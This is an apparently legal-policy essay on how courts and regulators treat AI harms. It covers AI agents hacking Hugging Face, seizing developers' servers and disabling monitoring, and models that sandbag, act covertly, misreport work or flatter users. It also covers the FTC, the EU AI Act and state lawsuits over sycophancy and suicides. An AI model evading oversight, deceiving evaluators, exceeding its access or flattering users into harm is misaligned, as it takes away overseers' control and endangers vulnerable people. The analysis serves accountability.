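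False assurances about safety are again the easiest target for the FTC, because they fit its test for deception. The FTC could also claim unfairness. In 2015 a federal appeals court let it sue the hotel group Wyndham over security so poor that hackers repeatedly stole guests' card details. The FTC could argue that failing to stop an AI agent from hacking others is no better than failing to keep hackers out. But Wyndham's guests were consumers who lost something, while the immediate victim in the Hugging Face case was another technology company. The FTC would have to show that the injury reached that company's users.

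The European Commission has a law written for AI, the AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and agents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company just for refusing to hand over information. That power would have helped Bonta, because a California attorney general has to ask a court to enforce a subpoena when the answer is inadequate.

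Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It also raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. Read literally, the exclusion could leave one of the year's most serious AI incidents outside the Act.

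The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. Exempting everything that happens during development would make little sense alongside that duty. If the experimental models were later versions of something OpenAI already sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that the duty covered them too. That argument is harder to make if they were entirely new. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the attack came in July 2026, weeks before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching them. The Commission may have a stronger case over what the companies did afterwards, including how they answered its questions.

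### If no outside computer had been harmed

Nearly every case over these incidents concerns intrusion into other people's computers, misleading assurances about safety, or both. In the broadest suit, four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law alone, and are asking only for an injunction. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several break-ins or attempts, including one on the University of New Mexico's digital library. It also lists two incidents of a different sort. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and another got past a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia.

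Those two incidents may be as useful as a break-in for judging how reliable the agents are. An agent that invents evidence in a murder case has failed badly, and could send the police after an innocent person. But a false report is usually a crime only if whoever made it knew it was false, and the company's employees may not have known about it at all. American lawyers have argued for years over whether getting past a paywall counts as unauthorised access.

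The legal position gets weaker still when the failure stays inside the company. This isn't hypothetical. Bonta says that swarms of experimental agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Boone reports that, in early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Each kind of failure would leave an authority with different options:

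| What the agents do | Computer-crime law | Public nuisance | Promise that could support a deception claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack another company's servers | Fits the act, but someone must have known | Arguable if the danger continues | "We contain our tests" |
| Send the police a false tip | Doesn't apply | Weak | "Our agents follow instructions" |
| Take over the developer's own servers | Hard to apply, as the developer owns them | Weak | "Our systems are secure" |
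| Disable monitoring and do nothing else | Hard to apply | Very weak | "We monitor our agents" |

In the bottom two rows, the company is both the culprit and the victim, so computer-crime law is of little use. Nuisance requires an effect on the public, or at least a serious threat of one. A court might accept that agents which can switch off their own monitoring pose such a threat, but that would be a bold ruling if they had not yet caused harm outside the company. Newer statutes on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, come closer to covering these cases because they require companies to report some dangerous behaviour even if it has not injured anyone.

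Otherwise an authority has to find a promise that the company broke, so the case depends on what the company chose to say in public. Suppose two developers suffer the same internal takeover. One has published a detailed policy promising constant monitoring, and the other has published nothing. A prosecutor can compare the first developer's policy with what happened, but the second developer may have broken no law, even if its agents were more dangerous and its security was worse.

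An authority would also have to hear about the takeover. Hugging Face noticed the attack and told OpenAI, but an outsider couldn't detect agents disabling alerts on a developer's own network. OpenAI disclosed that failure itself, and Bonta cited it in his complaint about six weeks later.

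## Deception by a model and deception about a model

The law on deceptive business practices depends on what a company told its customers, so false advertising about an AI system makes an easy case. False statements by the system itself seldom lead to a case, even when they leave customers with equally false beliefs.

### One falsehood, two cases

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. An FTC official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss", and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC Over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025) reports that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

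Suppose a teacher runs a student's essay through Workado's tool, which wrongly attributes it to an AI. A second teacher pastes the same essay into an ordinary chatbot, which gives the same wrong answer just as confidently. Both teachers wrongly accuse the student. The FTC applies its 1983 deception test to both companies, but it has a strong case against Workado and probably none against the chatbot's developer.

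The test requires a representation, omission or practice. Workado made an express numerical claim. The chatbot's developer said nothing about the essay, so a lawyer would have to treat the chatbot's answer as the developer's own statement, or find a broader claim in the developer's marketing that the answer contradicts.

The claim must also be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. A buyer has no easy way to check a figure like 98%. But most chatbots carry a warning that they can make mistakes, and the developer would say a reasonable teacher would have taken it seriously. The FTC could reply that few people do, and that a small warning doesn't correct the impression a confident answer gives.

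Last, the claim must be material to the consumer's choices about a product. People buy a detector for its accuracy, and Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, notes that the FTC can properly presume performance claims to be material. The chatbot's answer matters a great deal to the student, but it's less clear that the answer affected the teacher's decision to use the chatbot.

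The evidence is easier to get in Workado's case as well. A company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it, and one good test can show that it had none. A single wrong answer from a chatbot shows only that the chatbot made a mistake, and its developer had already said that it would make some. The FTC also doesn't have to prove that Workado meant to mislead anyone.

In neither case would the student get anything, because the student wasn't a customer.

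### What three sellers paid

| Seller | Claim | Evidence against it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workado | Its AI detector was 98% accurate | 53% accuracy on general-purpose content | No payment; it needs reliable evidence for future accuracy claims |
| Cox Media Group, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works | "Active Listening" used AI to target advertisements from conversations near smart devices | The service used no voice data and resold email lists at a markup | $930,000 in total; orders lasting 20 years |
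| Air AI | Its conversational AI could replace customer service staff and help make buyers large sums | Buyers often failed to recover their money and rarely got the promised refunds | $18 million judgment, with $50,000 payable; ban on selling business opportunities |

Cox Media Group owes $880,000 of the $930,000, and MindSift and 1010 Digital Works owe $25,000 each. The FTC will use the money to repay Cox Media Group's customers. According to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026), the orders became final on 26 August 2026, and none of the three companies admitted wrongdoing. The companies sold the service from 2023 to mid-2024, but there is no published total for customers' losses, so it's hard to judge whether the payment covers them.

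The companies also falsely told buyers that consumers had opted in to the listening. The FTC pointed out that a working version of Active Listening would itself have broken the law by collecting voice data from people's homes without adequate consent. That would have been much worse for the public than a misleading sales pitch was for some small businesses, but the companies paid for pretending to listen.

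Even when a case fits existing law perfectly, victims remain mostly uncompensated if the money has gone. In August 2025, the FTC alleged that Air AI's customers had lost as much as $250,000 each. The operators have to pay $50,000, which is a fifth of one such loss and less than 0.3% of the judgment. The FTC suspended the rest because the operators couldn't pay it.

The misrepresentation counts in Florida's suit against OpenAI, and the safety assurances in California's, apply the same approach to a company that can pay.

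### How often models mislead people

A simple error can count as model deception, but some researchers try to separate errors from something closer to lying. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and colleagues asked models neutral questions to find the answer each gave consistently. They then pressured the models to say something else, for instance by having them do public relations for a client. Many leading models contradicted their earlier answers in roughly 20% to 60% of cases. The researchers designed these situations to elicit such contradictions, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

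OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives figures from closer to ordinary use. An automated monitor checked the models' reasoning in a sample of real conversations for deception, such as claiming to have done work that the model hadn't done. It flagged 4.8% of answers from o3, an earlier model, and 2.1% from GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. In a separate test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about images. o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

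A rate of 2.1% is 21,000 answers in every million. Most are presumably harmless, and anyone who asked for a summary of a document can check it. But the total could include many cases where someone relied on work the model had never done.

Models can also mislead their developers. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports 26 tests for covert actions, such as hiding a broken rule or deliberately doing badly in an evaluation (sandbagging). OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before training designed to stop them, and in 0.4% afterwards. The improvement is harder to interpret because the trained model also produced more remarks about being tested, and this awareness explained part of the fall.

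Reading a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable check either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies, so today's rates may be quite different.

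Outsiders can also cause a model to mislead its users. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment by a foreign policy think tank, cites an experiment in which researchers planted false information in a dataset. AI systems reached false conclusions in about half of 450 trials and detected the manipulation in only 6%. A user who relied on those conclusions would be badly misinformed, but there would be no advertisement to complain about, and possibly nobody at the developer would have known about the manipulation.

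### The laws people have tried against false output

Defamation law protects people from false statements that damage their reputation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon worked out that the answer was wrong, so the judge held that a reasonable reader in the same position would not have taken it as fact. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had lost anything.

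Walters would have had a much stronger case if a reader had believed the chatbot and cancelled a contract with him. Courts elsewhere may also be less forgiving. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg granted an interim injunction against xAI after Grok falsely said that Campact, a campaign group, received public money. But defamation law helps only the person or organisation that the falsehood is about, so a user who gets false tax information from a chatbot has no claim under it.

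The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, and included his real home town. The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, arguing that a general warning about mistakes doesn't excuse a company from the duty. There seems to be no final decision yet on whether such an invented answer breaches the duty. The duty has an advantage over defamation because a regulator wouldn't need to prove that anybody believed the story, but it covers only information about identifiable people.

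Negligent misstatement covers careless statements that cause financial loss. The leading English case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, involved an advertising agency that lost money after a bank gave it a careless reference for a client. The House of Lords held in 1963 that someone who takes responsibility for information can owe a duty of care to the person relying on it. The bank still won because it had given the reference "without responsibility". A chatbot's warning that it can make mistakes resembles that disclaimer, though British statutes now limit how far a business can rely on an unreasonable disclaimer.

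Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, but another page of the airline's website said he couldn't. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

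The ruling doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot was probably an older, scripted kind, since the conversation took place in November 2022. The reasoning should still apply to a newer one, because a business that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about fares is speaking to its customers through it.

A chatbot's statement about its company's own service is close to ordinary advertising, which made Moffatt's case much easier than most. The same argument could help Allan Brooks, because ChatGPT's false claim to have escalated his conversation for human review was a statement about OpenAI's own service.

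### When the developer is the one deceived

Hardly any law applies when a model misleads its own developer during testing. Fraud requires a person who deceives, consumer protection requires a consumer, and the developer can't sensibly sue itself. A legal question usually arises only once the developer passes the false result on.

Suppose a model sandbags a test of whether it can help design a pathogen, and its developer then announces that the model lacks this ability. The announcement could be deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act even if everyone at the company believed it. The company's best defence would be that it had a reasonable basis for the claim. That defence weakens as more research on sandbagging appears, because a careful developer would have checked whether the model was sandbagging.

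California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most capable models, is more lenient on this point. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption might well cover a company whose own model had deceived it.

SB 53 is also one of the few laws to mention deception by a model directly. Developers must report to the state, normally within 15 days, if a model uses deceptive techniques against them to get around their controls or monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk. The rule sensibly excludes evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour, since developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid the most revealing tests. But much of what researchers know about model deception comes from these evaluations, and the rule doesn't require developers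 to report what they find there.

SB 53 requires developers to report the deception but doesn't make it unlawful to have a deceptive model. In the EU, developers who follow a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. Both sets of rules depend heavily on the developer noticing the deception.

### The FTC's proposal on steering

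The FTC came closest to treating a model's answers as deceptive in July 2026, when it proposed a policy statement on undisclosed objectives. In an executive order about state AI laws, President Trump had told the agency to issue a policy statement.

The FTC reasons that AI companies advertise their systems as trying to give the best answer, and that customers believe them. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes the FTC's main example, a developer that alters factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that such steering may be deceptive even when a company does it to comply with a state law.

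There is a reasonable case for parts of the proposal. Sayyed, a former FTC official who criticises much of it, agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions should know if its design serves aims they wouldn't expect. He also accepts that motive is irrelevant and that a company can't use its terms of service to correct a misleading impression. FDD argues that the problem is bigger than the FTC thinks. It cites a finding that people click on the sources in an AI search summary only 1% of the time, and wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on the state media of hostile governments.

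Sayyed mainly objects that the FTC hasn't shown that companies made the promise it attributes to them. The FTC relies partly on slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which the law normally treats as puffery, meaning vague praise that nobody takes literally. It also cites a report that over 90% of users don't check AI answers. Sayyed points out that this may show that users rely on the answers, but not what they think the developer trained the model to do. He suggests surveys, which the agency has used in other cases about implied claims.

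The FTC is also selective. Its examples of steering mostly involve left-wing aims, and it exempts refusals for reasons such as cybersecurity, although a chatbot that refuses a request also fails to give the user what they asked for. If the principle is about undisclosed aims, it should apply to all of them, unless there is evidence that users expect some and not others.

*In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, raises a more basic objection under the First Amendment. The groups compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers that promise to report the truth to change their editing or print a prominent disclaimer. They add that a company can usually cure a false claim by no longer making it, but the FTC would expect the company to redesign its product or publish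 a warning that satisfies the agency. Keith Fentonmiller makes a similar point in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). The FTC declined in 2004 to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant judging the news itself.

The comparison with newspapers is strongest for contested questions, where no agency can establish the right answer, and weaker for plain facts about what a system did. Sayyed proposes limiting the policy to verifiable facts, such as whether a system consulted the sources it identified or followed a stated constraint. Such a policy would come much closer to covering the behaviour OpenAI found in its own traffic, where models claimed to have done work they hadn't. As written, the proposal targets deliberate steering and excludes errors caused by technical limits. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that a company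 could still deceive customers by overstating its system's accuracy, but that is again a false statement about the model.

The proposal's effect on state law is even more doubtful. The FTC singles out Colorado's revised AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Sayyed doubts that federal law overrides it, because a company can obey both by adjusting its model for Colorado and telling users about the change. The FTC accepts that a clear disclosure can prevent deception, so the two laws do not seem to conflict.

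The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August, a month after comments closed, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final version wouldn't have the force of law, so if the agency sues over steering, a judge will have to decide independently whether Section 5 covers it.

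## Sycophancy

The FTC's proposal covers developers who steer a chatbot's answers on purpose, but a developer can also make a chatbot sycophantic by accident. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted screenshots in which ChatGPT praised absurd business plans and congratulated someone on giving up their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and its explanation is one of the clearest accounts of how sycophancy arises.

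### From approval to flattery

Developers often refine a chatbot by showing people pairs of answers and asking which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. If two answers have scores a and b, the usual formula is

P(a person prefers the first answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty, β, for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If this training worked perfectly, it would multiply the odds of the chatbot giving the first answer instead of the second by e^((a − b)/β).

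Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give a flattering or a frank answer about a business plan, and raters prefer the flattering one 55% of the time. The gap between the two answers' scores is then 0.2. With β at 0.1, the trained chatbot flatters 88% of the time, and with β at 0.05, 98%. Real training stops short of this ideal, and developers also reward accuracy, but a slight preference among raters can still become a strong habit in the model.

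People seem to prefer answers that agree with the user's beliefs. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that such agreement was among the best predictors of which answer people chose in a set of human comparisons.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that releasing a sycophantic model update had been "the wrong call". The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company released the update even though some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It had no specific test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update liked it.

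A lawyer suing OpenAI for negligence could use nearly all of this, because it shows that OpenAI had a warning but gave more weight to evidence that users approved. It is much less useful for proving that OpenAI wanted to flatter anyone.

### How common it is and what it does

Researchers use "sycophancy" for at least two behaviours. A model may abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or it may take the user's side in a matter of judgement. *SycEval* (2025), by Fanous and colleagues, tested the first by challenging three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The researchers reported sycophancy in 58% of cases, but in most of those the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. It changed a right answer to a wrong one in about 15% of all cases.

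Siding with the user seems to be more common and is closer to what the lawsuits describe. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of posts from a Reddit forum in which readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

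Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right in a personal dispute and less willing to repair it. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and preferred it, so a company that trains on their ratings would reward the behaviour that misled them.

*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), by Rathje and colleagues, found a similar effect in politics. In experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain. Participants thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the one that argued with them was biased.

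None of these experiments shows that a chatbot can make a healthy person delusional, and it would be unethical to run one that tried. The best evidence from real use is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, often because Claude had confirmed a far-fetched belief. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 such conversations daily. But the researchers judged what a conversation could do to someone, and usually couldn't see what happened afterwards.

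*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who updates a belief after each reply from a chatbot that tends to support whatever the user already thinks. Some simulated users became confident of something false. This happened even when the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and even when the chatbot could state only true facts, because it could choose the facts that suited the user. If the simulation is even roughly right, two common legal remedies, bans on false statements and warning labels, would each miss some of the harm.

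### Garcia, Raine and Brooks

Bereaved families brought the first important cases. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She also accepted that the app was a product for liability purposes, as long as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

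Sycophancy doesn't fall clearly on either side of that line. The company can say that every flattering sentence expresses an idea. A plaintiff can reply that the tendency to flatter is a feature of the design, because it comes from training and appears whatever the subject. The plaintiff's argument seems better when the evidence is statistical. For example, Steven Adler's finding that ChatGPT agreed with Allan Brooks in 86% of its messages describes a defect without depending on what any one message said.

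The ruling binds no other court. No appeals court will review it in Garcia's case because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. OpenAI is now contesting the same point. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow has answered that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI.

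The argument about factual information would help OpenAI much less in a sycophancy case like Brooks's, because he isn't complaining that ChatGPT gave him facts he then misused.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death, praised the clarity of his thinking about it and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might notice. OpenAI has denied responsibility, saying that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then go back to agreeing with the user.

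Brooks's suit was one of seven that two legal groups filed together that November. Four concerned suicides, and the others, like his, concerned people who survived. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) later recounted that ChatGPT told Brooks he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory fully, and that he bought one immediately. This may matter more in court than the flattery itself, because the purchase ties his false belief to a decision about a product, which makes it much easier to fit into consumer law.

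### The letter of December 2025

State attorneys general had seen these complaints before they wrote to 13 AI companies on 9 December 2025. They called a model sycophantic if it "single-mindedly pursues human approval", including by validating doubts, fuelling anger or urging impulsive actions. Much of that wording came from OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, so OpenAI would find it awkward to call the definition unfair.

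The Attorneys General listed four civil duties: to warn, to avoid selling defective products, to refrain from unfair or deceptive practices, and to protect children's privacy online. They also asked companies to make 16 changes by 16 January 2026. These included testing for sycophancy before releasing a model, notifying users who had received harmful flattery, and keeping decisions about revenue separate from decisions about safety. Companies were also asked to recall a product if they couldn't stop its dangerous outputs. No statute required most of these changes.

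The four older crimes they cited fit a chatbot unevenly:

- **Soliciting a crime.** Pennsylvania's statute requires an intention to promote or facilitate the crime. It would be very hard to show that anyone at an AI company had one.
- **Coercing someone into suicide.** In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court upheld a young woman's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself. Words were enough, and so was recklessness. This is probably the most useful precedent of the four for a prosecutor, though Carter knew exactly whom she was talking to and what was happening.
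- **Corrupting a minor.** The Pennsylvania law applies to offenders aged 18 or over. Its drafters plainly weren't thinking of software.
- **Giving therapy without a licence.** A prosecutor may not need to prove an intention to harm anyone, but would have to show that comforting a distressed user amounts to practising therapy.

Flattery isn't an element of any of these crimes. If a chatbot tells a boy he is right to hate his teacher, criminal law might apply only if the conversation turns to hurting the teacher.

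Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI illustrates this. Attorney General James Uthmeier's theory is that ChatGPT aided the gunman by answering practical questions, so whether it also flattered him makes little difference. His office said the investigation was still under way when the state filed its civil suit on 1 June 2026.

In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed a civil suit against Character Technologies over harm to children. It was probably the first state suit against a maker of companion chatbots. Bloomberg Government called the complaint a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer-protection, privacy and children's laws.

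### Florida's ten counts

Florida's complaint is the fullest attempt so far to make sycophancy a legal wrong. All ten counts are against OpenAI, and nine are also against its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

| Count | Claim | How well sycophancy fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Unfair practices | Fairly well; Florida cites features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" |
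| II | Unconscionable practices | Poorly; the doctrine mostly concerns one-sided contracts |
| III | Deceptive practices | Indirectly, through claims about safety and the chatbot's pretence of feeling |
| IV | Unfair collection of children's data | Not at all |
| V, VI | Negligence and gross negligence | Well, if OpenAI rushed its testing |
| VII | Defective design | Very well, if a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product |
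| VIII | Failure to warn | Well, though a warning may not help users much |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | Indirectly; it concerns the claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" |
| X | Public nuisance | Arguably, if Florida can show harm to public health |

In Count III, Florida argues that OpenAI falsely represents ChatGPT as having human characteristics whenever the chatbot uses "I" or emotional language. This argument treats the model's words as the company's own statements, a step that is usually missing when a chatbot misleads someone. If a court agreed, "I'm so proud of you" could be a deceptive claim about a product. OpenAI can answer that hardly any adult believes ChatGPT is a person, but that answer is weaker for a child, and the law takes the audience into account.

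The claim for defective design is stronger than most in one respect. A plaintiff usually has to show that a safer design was possible, and OpenAI already had one in the version that the April 2025 update replaced. OpenAI's tests found sycophancy in 14.5% of GPT-4o's answers but about 5% of those from GPT-5, which it released four months after the update. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove that a product was defective, but courts may allow them as proof that a safer design was feasible if the company denies that it was.

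Florida's lawyers overreach on intent. They call sycophancy a feature that OpenAI "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations", to obtain training data and sell subscriptions. But Uthmeier had signed the attorneys general's letter six months earlier, which says that training on user feedback can make models more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". OpenAI's lawyers will probably cite it. Florida doesn't need to prove that intent for most of its counts. Even the civil penalties, of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, require only that OpenAI should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

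Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Florida cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". But users had chosen to share these conversations, and "yes" is often the right answer. Florida also cites a four-week trial in which people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier. The researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so perhaps the lonelier people talked to it more.

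Florida says that Adam Raine, Brooks and several others used GPT-4o. OpenAI also says it retired that version in February 2026, four months before Florida sued, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. Retiring the model is no defence to a claim for past damage, but it makes it harder to argue that a court must urgently stop the flattery.

The parties spent the summer arguing about where to hold the case. It reached a federal court in Fort Pierce, partly because Count IV relies on a federal children's privacy law. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports the state's reply that many of its allegations, such as those about product testing and reliability, have nothing to do with that law. In September the federal court ruled that it had no jurisdiction and sent the case back to Highlands County,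 according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026).

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. He also wants it to restrict ChatGPT's first-person language and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

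The last of these requests comes closest to sycophancy. But Uthmeier's argument for urgency relies heavily on AI agents that broke into other people's computers, including in the attack on Hugging Face, and a long-established law covers such break-ins. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as under deliberation, with the motion as its latest entry.

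### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. At least four of their attorneys general had signed the December letter. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that every state except Arizona has a Republican attorney general, and that the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who took part in litigation against Meta in 2023.

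Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the states' shared theory that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others. But they accuse OpenAI of violating consumer-protection law, in large part by misleading people about safety and not disclosing known risks. Arizona put the deception claim in the title of its announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

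Even if a state can't sue a company over its chatbot's flattery, it can sue the company for not disclosing it. But the company could answer much of that complaint by prominently warning users that its chatbot tends to agree with them. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, knowing about the sycophancy didn't fully protect the user. The states' unfairness and design arguments would still apply after such a warning, so they matter more for changing the product.

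The states ask for changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Like Florida, they cite agents that hacked other companies. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) quotes Idaho's lawyers as warning of "a plausible threat of civilisational collapse". It's hard to see how a court would measure that risk under a statute about misleading customers.

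OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company already has parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections. He said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." OpenAI says teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average could hide a small number of very heavy users, and the lawsuits are about those users.

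AsiaOne notes that all the states' allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The campaign group Common Sense Media says some of the new protections don't work as intended. The suits are less than two months old, and OpenAI may try to move them to federal court, as happened with Florida's suit. The states have reason for optimism because Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers and social media. Meta's case also concerned a product that people enjoyed using, and the states that sued it had spent years gathering evidence.

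### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators have written a few laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue. Operators must have a way to detect signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours during a long conversation. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that doesn't comply.

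California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires chatbot operators to publish a plan for dealing with suicidal users and to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. For users they know are minors, operators must suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, without waiting for an official to act.

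A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT may well fall under California's definition, which covers systems capable of meeting a person's social needs. New York's definition is narrower, and a company could argue that its chatbot doesn't ask about feelings unless the user raises them.

Neither law limits flattery. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted techniques that reward users unpredictably to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that part. Washington State came closer with a 2026 law, effective January 2027, that requires operators to take measures against manipulative techniques aimed at minors. The law's examples include excessive praise meant to create an emotional attachment or prolong use.

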